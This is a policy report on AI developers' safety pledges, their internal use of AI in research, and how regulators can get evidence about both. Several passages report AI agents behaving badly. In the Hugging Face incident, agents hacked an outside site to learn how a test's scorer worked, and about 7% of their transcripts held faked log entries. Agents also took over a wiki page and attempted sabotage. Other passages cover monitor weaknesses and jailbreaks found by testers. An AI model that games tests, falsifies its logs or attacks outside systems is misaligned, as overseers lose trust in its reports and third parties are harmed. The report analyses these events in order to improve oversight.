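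Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither seems likely soon. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor with such a model can't show it has contained the risk. Anthropic also decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

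Dropping the pledge may have made Anthropic more candid. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced the company to stop. In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Securities law gave Anthropic another reason to disclose this, so the admission doesn't prove that the old rule had discouraged honesty. But a government that attaches heavy duties to a threshold should let someone other than the company decide when a model has reached it.

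According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but the companies' documents support at least part of this finding. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

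### What studies of compliance measured

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They counted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

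The average score was 53%. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%. These scores are precise enough to rank OpenAI above Apple, but not above Anthropic. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic amounts to one answer, and the two researchers initially disagreed on 24% of the answers.

A "no" meant that the researchers had found too little public evidence, not that they had shown a company had broken its commitment. The companies had not promised to publish most of this information and have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. A "yes" could also mean very little. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't produce any. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them.

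Protecting model weights was the weakest area. Wang and colleagues give two averages for it, 17% and 22.9%. The 17% figure must be the right one, because 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the other five got at most two of the three available points, so the average can't be above 20.8%.

Companies made the next major set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had published no framework. This is the easiest finding to check, because anyone can look for the frameworks.

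*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that existed, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause.

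Anthropic's scores of 80% and 34% are compatible because Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies had kept some rather vague promises, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the companies had promised. Neither team could check whether Anthropic followed its own framework internally. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends paying outsiders to check this, and notes that Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, have committed to doing so.

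Anthropic has also reviewed itself and reported several lapses from the first year of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). These included a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by doubling the interval between tests, which shows how easily a company can change a voluntary rule after breaking it.

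### The pauses of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and Amodei and Pachocki signed it. Both companies then announced pauses in training. Some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses, but OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in.

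On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also did no reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. On 7 August, after signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure research environments.

OpenAI's figures show that in the week after the August restrictions, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, enough to offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the other models already had nearly three times as many chips as the Astra-class models, so the total fell by only about 2%. The figures cover only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, but they suggest that someone monitoring the company's electricity use would not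 have noticed the change.

OpenAI published these figures itself, but its disclosures have been incomplete. In the same week, Fortune (2026) reported evidence that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed.

In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Outsiders could see that the model wasn't released but couldn't confirm why. Companies also skip versions for ordinary reasons, such as having a better one nearly ready, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

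Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November. Mathur reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

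*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the old starting date and the new one. This is fair, and even if both dates are right, outsiders can't tell whether the company would have been ready in November. But the post also notes that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Because the prospectus is a legal document, it is better evidence of the delay than Amodei's essay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, though index funds had to buy them that day. If investors reward a delay, a less careful company might announce one too.

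To verify a pause in training, an outsider would need a clear definition of which runs the company was stopping. They would also need the company's scheduler logs from before and after the start date, which record what each chip was working on. Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access as employees, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). The researchers might be able to check the January start date if their access covers those logs and Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

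An earlier review of Anthropic shows why permission to publish matters. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* from Boston 25 News. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

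### Which statements to rely on

Officials can rely most on statements that somebody outside the company can confirm or enforce. For example, a supplier can confirm a contract for computing power, and California and Delaware can take OpenAI to court over its promises to them. Admissions that embarrass a company are usually reliable too, though they may be incomplete. An announced pause is good evidence that managers are willing to be seen slowing down, but officials should ask for the logs before concluding that the company did slow down.

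A technical target with a deadline can be worth acting on even if the developer will probably miss it. If a regulator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028, it should still have reporting rules ready by then, because it can't write them in a week.

A company's mission statement is not a good reason to do without a law, and neither is a pledge whose conditions the company judges for itself. Anthropic scored highest for its written commitments, but it withdrew its best-known pledge before it reached the most difficult thresholds. Nine months later, it delayed a training run even though its policy no longer contained the pledge. In this case, the written policy was a poor guide to what the company would do.

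Laws can make pledges firmer, but they can also encourage companies to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. The easiest way to avoid the fine is to write a weak framework. Anthropic now keeps a separate framework for legal purposes, and Mowshowitz relays a critic's complaint that this framework places no binding limits on models used inside the company.

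Legislators could prevent this by setting the minimum contents of a framework. They could also require notice before a company weakens its framework. California gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish the change and their reasons for it, and by then a company may already have started a training run that the old version prohibited.

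## Measuring how AI is used inside the companies

Staff at leading developers use new models to write code, run experiments and build successor models before the public has access. A law that applies only once a model is released does not cover this use. Most project evidence on internal deployment comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what the companies publish about automating their research as patchy and voluntary.

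### Working before release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release publicly (Buntz, 2026, *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*). Staff had already used the model widely during the later stages of development. Before giving them wide access, Anthropic allowed 24 hours to test whether the model would misbehave.

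By November Anthropic had several unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists three, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. The first finished at least three months before METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's internal data, published its findings on 5 November.

OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to "monitor and debug the training run" for new versions of Codex.

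An official who sees only released models can also misjudge how fast a company is moving. Anthropic had estimated from its public models that they were improving about 1.7 times as fast as before October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the figure rose to about 1.9 when METR included the unreleased ones. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help.)

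### Fourteen metrics

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics covering the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and oversight, which means understanding the research and being able to correct it.

| Metric | Extent | Pace | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of research tasks | ✓ | ✓ | |
| AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
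| Share of deliberately planted sabotage that monitors catch | | | ✓ |
| Tests for misbehaviour such as cheating or sabotage | | | ✓ |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | ✓ | | ✓ |
| How researchers spend their time | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | | | ✓ |
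| Incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | | | ✓ |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Distribution of compute | ✓ | | |
| Capital share of research spending | ✓ | | |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | ✓ | | ✓ |

Automation can make oversight harder because there is more work to check and fewer people know the code well. But AI agents also leave detailed logs, which other AI systems can help read, and this can make oversight easier. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to track the gap between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

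Most of these metrics measure automation that has already happened. They can also miss a bottleneck. If AI does everything except choose the direction of research, automating that last step might change the metrics only slightly but speed up progress a great deal.

### Five metrics in detail

To measure how researchers spend their time, a company would install software that sorts what is on their screens into activities, such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI and reviewing its work. A shift from writing code to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Review time also helps show how closely people check the work, but it has to be compared with the amount of work to check. If researchers double their review time from 10% of the week to 20% while the amount of code grows eightfold, each line gets a quarter as much review time as before. The software would miss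 any thinking that people do away from their desks, and a change in the company's priorities could shift how they spend their time without any change in automation.

AI companies divide their compute among training, experiments, evaluation, their own AI agents, and customers. If the agents' share rises faster than the customers' share, the company is probably automating more of its research. Comparing the two shares helps separate automation from ordinary growth, although a surge or slump in sales can distort the comparison. Agents can also do much more work without their share rising. For example, if a company's total compute triples and its agents need half as much compute for each task, they can do six times as much work with a constant 10% share. Companies may differ in what they count as experiments and what they count as training.

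Anthropic has published a small part of this breakdown. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. For R&D done by AI, the share was about 12%. Anthropic warned that compute is an imperfect measure of its attention to safety, because some safety research takes a lot of people's time but little compute. One week of data is also weak evidence about the trend.

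Capital share is the simplest of the five to calculate. It is the cost of compute for R&D divided by all R&D spending, including salaries. A company that spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on other R&D costs has a capital share of 75%. If AI takes over researchers' work, that share should rise. But if the price of compute rises by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 82% without any more automation. A larger training run also raises it. A company could also automate a great deal and pay its remaining researchers so much more that the share stays the same. The figure is more useful alongside the distribution of compute, which shows whether the extra money went to training or to AI agents.

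For high-stakes decisions, Chan and colleagues suggest a short survey whenever managers approve a training run, divide compute among teams or decide to deploy a model. The survey would cover whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data, drafted the memo, raised a risk that changed the decision, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. It would also cover how crucial the AI was and how closely people supervised it. More AI involvement would suggest more automation and a greater need for oversight, because mistakes in these decisions have worse consequences. But managers may not want to admit how much they relied on AI, and their answers wouldn't show whether the decisions were good.

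The incident metric counts attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, insert hidden weaknesses into code or manipulate test results. For each incident, the company records what the AI tried to do, how staff detected it, how severe it was and whether the AI seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rise in incidents would suggest that the research needs more oversight, but it could also mean that the company has more agents or better monitors. A fall could mean that the AI has become better at hiding its attempts.

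Planting sabotage attempts helps with this problem. If monitors catch 80% of the planted attempts and 40 real ones, the true number of real attempts may be around 50. This estimate will be too low if the real attempts are subtler than the planted ones.

Anthropic now monitors AI agents on a large scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. The blocked decisions were not necessarily attempts at subversion, so the total can't be used as an incident count.

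A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week and sent about 50 to human reviewers. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If so, the system sends reviewers about one in every one to two million transcripts. That may be enough if the automatic filters are good, but the low number of human reviews isn't evidence that they are.

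Chan and colleagues recommend that governments collect four of the five metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. The exception is researchers' time, because someone first has to build software to measure it and address employees' privacy.

### What companies should disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions for companies to answer about any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. This includes models that customers can use, because a public model with access to the training code can also do harm inside the company.

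| Category | What to disclose | What could be public | What to keep confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models, scores on research tests, share of internal AI use, any large advantage over public models | Broad summaries, with the model's family after a short delay | Detailed compute figures, and the model's family at first |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, share of training-code changes that experts review and how | General types of task | Exact place in the training process, and details of autonomy |
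| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, attempts to defeat them, scores on tests for misbehaviour | Methods of training models to behave well, and outlines of safeguards | Details that would help someone evade a monitor |
| Governance | Banned uses, staff rules, planned responses to bad behaviour, policy reviews, who has access | Summaries of rules and procedures | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

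The confidential details would go to regulators or to trusted outside reviewers. Charnock and colleagues want a report after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. Reporting only when a company releases a model would miss ongoing work that isn't tied to a particular product.

Companies have some reason to keep this information secret. A description of a monitor's blind spots could help an attacker or a misbehaving model, and news that a company had moved much of its compute to automated research might push its rivals to do the same. But Charnock and colleagues would, for now, let companies decide what to make public, so a company could cite a real security concern to withhold an embarrassing fact.

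If companies won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones?
3. What safeguards do its internal models have?
4. What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

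They chose these questions partly because answering them puts little burden on companies. The list leaves out how long models work without human steering and how much compute they use, from which a policymaker could learn more about the extent of automation. A regulator with legal power to demand answers should probably ask for those as well.

Someone also needs to check the answers, because companies could mislead about facts that nobody outside can see. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later expose them, but that seems too optimistic for facts of this kind.

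### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and Google have published some numbers on automation, all of them self-reported.

| Figure | What it counts | Who did the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic R&D Automation Index: 26% in August 2026, from under 1% in February | R&D work in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision | Anthropic, using its own models |
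| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code in May 2026 | Code written by Claude that the company accepted into its codebase | Anthropic |
| Google: 50% of new code, reported in early 2026 | New code generated by AI | Google |

The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). The 26% is the share of work at AL4, where AI "leads". More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so close to two-thirds was at AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic put none of the work at AL5.

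Raters have to use Slack messages and other work records to distinguish close direction from supervision, and the headline figure depends heavily on where they set the threshold. If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it. How tasks are weighted also matters, because a hundred small bug fixes may be worth less than one new training method. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work.

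An outside team could check the index by re-rating a random sample of tasks from the original records. With 400 tasks and a true share of 26%, chance alone would usually move the result by no more than about four percentage points. A much larger difference would mean that the outsiders and Anthropic's models applied the scale differently.

The figure for merged code comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June. That figure is compatible with the much lower 26%, because Claude can write nearly all the code for an experiment while a researcher directs every step.

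A high share of code also doesn't show how much more the engineers achieved. If they write as much as before and AI adds nine low-value lines for each of theirs, AI has written 90% of the code but the company may have gained very little. For this reason, an October 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

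Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. According to The Decoder, it conceded that this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and concise as before. The sceptics doubt this assumption, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

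Google's 50% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 80%. The figures are months apart, in a year when companies' use of AI was rising fast. Google also writes code for search, maps and many other products, so its share is weaker evidence about AI research. The share also depends on how code is counted, even within one company. In June 2024 Google's researchers said AI supplied half of code characters, leaving copied and pasted text out of the total. That October its chief executive put AI's share of new code at more than a quarter.

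### Staff estimates and outside checks

The most dramatic figures come from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The Decoder reports a median fourfold productivity gain among 130 employees. By October, employees using the best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

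People are also bad at judging their own speed. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

Even if an employee really does some tasks 12 times as fast, the rest of the job limits the overall gain. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit, because human review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code.

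Anthropic's assessment in August was much lower than its employees' later estimates. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the old rate is compatible with Anthropic's finding. METR compared the current pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic compared it with what the pace would be now without AI. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, those figures imply that Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, and that AI multiplies that rate by about 1.7. METR's plausible range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, would put AI's multiplier between about 1.2 and 2.1,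 and most of that range is below a doubling.

METR's estimate is better evidence than the staff polls because METR examined Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 key staff. But in the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

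Anthropic's staff also told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. A company could therefore gain a great deal from models that would fail if left to run a whole research project alone. The Indian Express reports that METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

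## Obtaining evidence that companies do not volunteer

A government can ask a developer how it uses its unreleased models. The developer may refuse, answer vaguely or leave out the most damaging details, so officials also need ways to get evidence that don't depend on the developer's goodwill.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) criticized governments for learning about AI from occasional meetings with experts when they could measure it continuously, as they do inflation. They wanted officials to do the measuring themselves, so that the state would have staff who understood the technology. They predicted that nasty surprises would otherwise lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

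One of Whittlestone and Clark's main examples was product testing. In 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than 100 facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark said they did not want governments to have more access to company information than an ordinary customer gets.

That limit made sense while most of the risk came from products on sale, but a customer can't inspect a model that only the company's staff use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the September 2026 paper in which Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider compulsory reports from inside the companies and auditors stationed there. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats whistleblower protection and compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware as the minimum.

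| Channel | What it reveals best | Who learns it | How fast | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Incidents and risks the company has noticed | Mostly regulators | Days for incidents, months for routine reports | Often nobody |
| Government testing | What a model can do, and how easily its safeguards fail | The testers and the company | Usually around a release | The testers, using what the company supplies |
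| Outside audits | Whether internal records support the company's claims | The auditor, then the public in edited form | Weeks to months | The auditor, within an agreed scope |
| Evaluators inside the company | Everyday decisions and unreleased models | The evaluators, and anyone they may tell | As things happen | The evaluators |
| Incident investigations | How one failure happened | The investigators, then the public | Weeks to years | The investigators |
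| Whistleblowers | What managers would rather hide | Whoever they tell | Unpredictable | Whoever receives the report |

Reporting duties are the cheapest of these channels and probably the weakest, because a regulator gets only what the company has noticed and written down. They work better if the company thinks an auditor or an employee might expose an omission.

### What the law makes companies report

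| Law | Main reporting duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
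| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Describe how the company uses a model in its own work; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the Act |

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires only large developers to publish frameworks and provide internal-use summaries. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation.

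The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from an actual catastrophe, and theft of model weights or loss of control of a model if either hurts someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began during a test. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. A lawyer might still argue that the clause on deception applied, since the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke deception. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to monitoring during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI calls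 for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

A shorter deadline would not have helped much in July, because the time limit starts only when the company discovers an incident. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly announced an intrusion.

European law is stronger on paper. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Article 55 of the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and secure their infrastructure. The European Commission can also demand documents, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. But the Act applies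 to models on the European market, and it is unclear how far it covers a research model that a company never means to sell, like the one that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can't easily find out what companies have filed. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Officials who pass them on to other agencies must consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, does not have to publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents until 2027, so outsiders can't currently tell how many incident reports, if any, California has received.

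Outsiders can check whether companies have published the documents they have to publish. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a September claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. However, only California's attorney general can ask a court to penalise the company if it did not publish them.

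Chan and colleagues argue that current laws either cover internal AI research poorly or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A developer could therefore submit every quarterly summary on time without including any figure for how much of its research AI does.

### Testers, auditors and resident inspectors

Companies have less influence over a government test than over their own reports. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around them, including universal jailbreaks, which are phrasings that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. The companies used the results to strengthen the filters, but they had given access voluntarily.

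Auditors can also examine a company's internal systems. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In another METR project this year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call it the first assessment of risks from internal use to cover several companies.

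Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require outside evaluation before a company starts using a new system internally, or station auditors inside some companies. They compare this with nuclear power and banking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at each commercial nuclear site. These inspectors have a legal right to enter the plant, and the commission moves them on after at most seven years so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. The six outside researchers at Anthropic, by contrast, have employee-level access because the company invited them.

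Inspectors can miss a problem even when they have a legal right to be on site. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion while dozens of federal examiners were working at the bank. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had omitted important data on those trades from its routine reports to the examiners. An inspector at an AI company would also need permission to search the company's records and enough expertise to know what to search for.

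### Protecting employees who report problems

Employees can report things an inspector wouldn't think to ask about. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. A large developer must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel for reports and monthly updates on its response.

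These protections don't cover engineers outside the safety team or anyone who goes to a newspaper. California's general labour law protects other employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities, but much of the behaviour that worries AI researchers is legal. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026.

Whistleblower protection is more useful if someone can investigate what is reported. If an employee says that managers switched off a monitor during a training run, a resident inspector could look at the logs that afternoon. Without an inspector, the attorney general would have only an allegation and a denial, and might spend months in legal argument over access to the logs.

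### The Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what outsiders could and couldn't examine after an incident. Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The two organisations had agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the AI agents did and why.

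On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set. It used a simpler rule this time, selecting every test transcript that mentioned the main message board.

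METR checked the larger set by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. With only the first set, METR could have described the attack but couldn't have reliably counted the attackers.

OpenAI published its report on the same day as METR's. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, although OpenAI had drawn on METR's findings in writing it.

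The two accounts emphasize different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the report, identifies attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Many could already produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers they had got by cheating. OpenAI's summary mentions this belief too. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully won't stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

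METR also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, where an agent had made one command look like another. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. But the agents had started learning to falsify their logs, which matters for regulators who plan to rely on such logs.

The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI says one of its teams saw agents using a message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know what this meant. METR did not check that failure, which a regulator would probably care about more than anything the agents wrote to each other. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security company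 CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but they were working for OpenAI.

METR's investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The analysis agents made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied.

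OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, METR could say at the top whether the removals mattered. It wrote that, apart from the cases it marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Every edited audit should carry a statement like this, because readers can't otherwise tell a harmless cut from a serious one. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its wording decisions.

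A LessWrong forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The board can demand evidence, and airlines can't edit the board's reports. People suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions in court, which gives companies less reason to resist. However, NTSB investigations usually take a year or two, whereas METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI. A government could use both methods, starting with a quick voluntary review and requiring a compulsory investigation for serious incidents.

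### Reasons not to publish everything

The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Outsiders could then analyze the records themselves, but people can also learn how to carry out an attack from the records of a successful one.

Charnock and colleagues take seriously the companies' objections that figures on compute can reveal a new training run long before release, and that the hardest tests of research ability are expensive to run reliably. They expect most of the work of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. Later reports could reuse material that the company already prepares for regulators.

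A company that must publish everything it finds may decide not to look very hard. Publishing can also lower standards if a developer points to a competitor's weaker safeguards to excuse its own. Confidential audits avoid much of these problems, but the public then has to trust the auditor.

Companies also argue that disclosure could speed up a race between them. The mathematical version of this argument supports only part of their claim.

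### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

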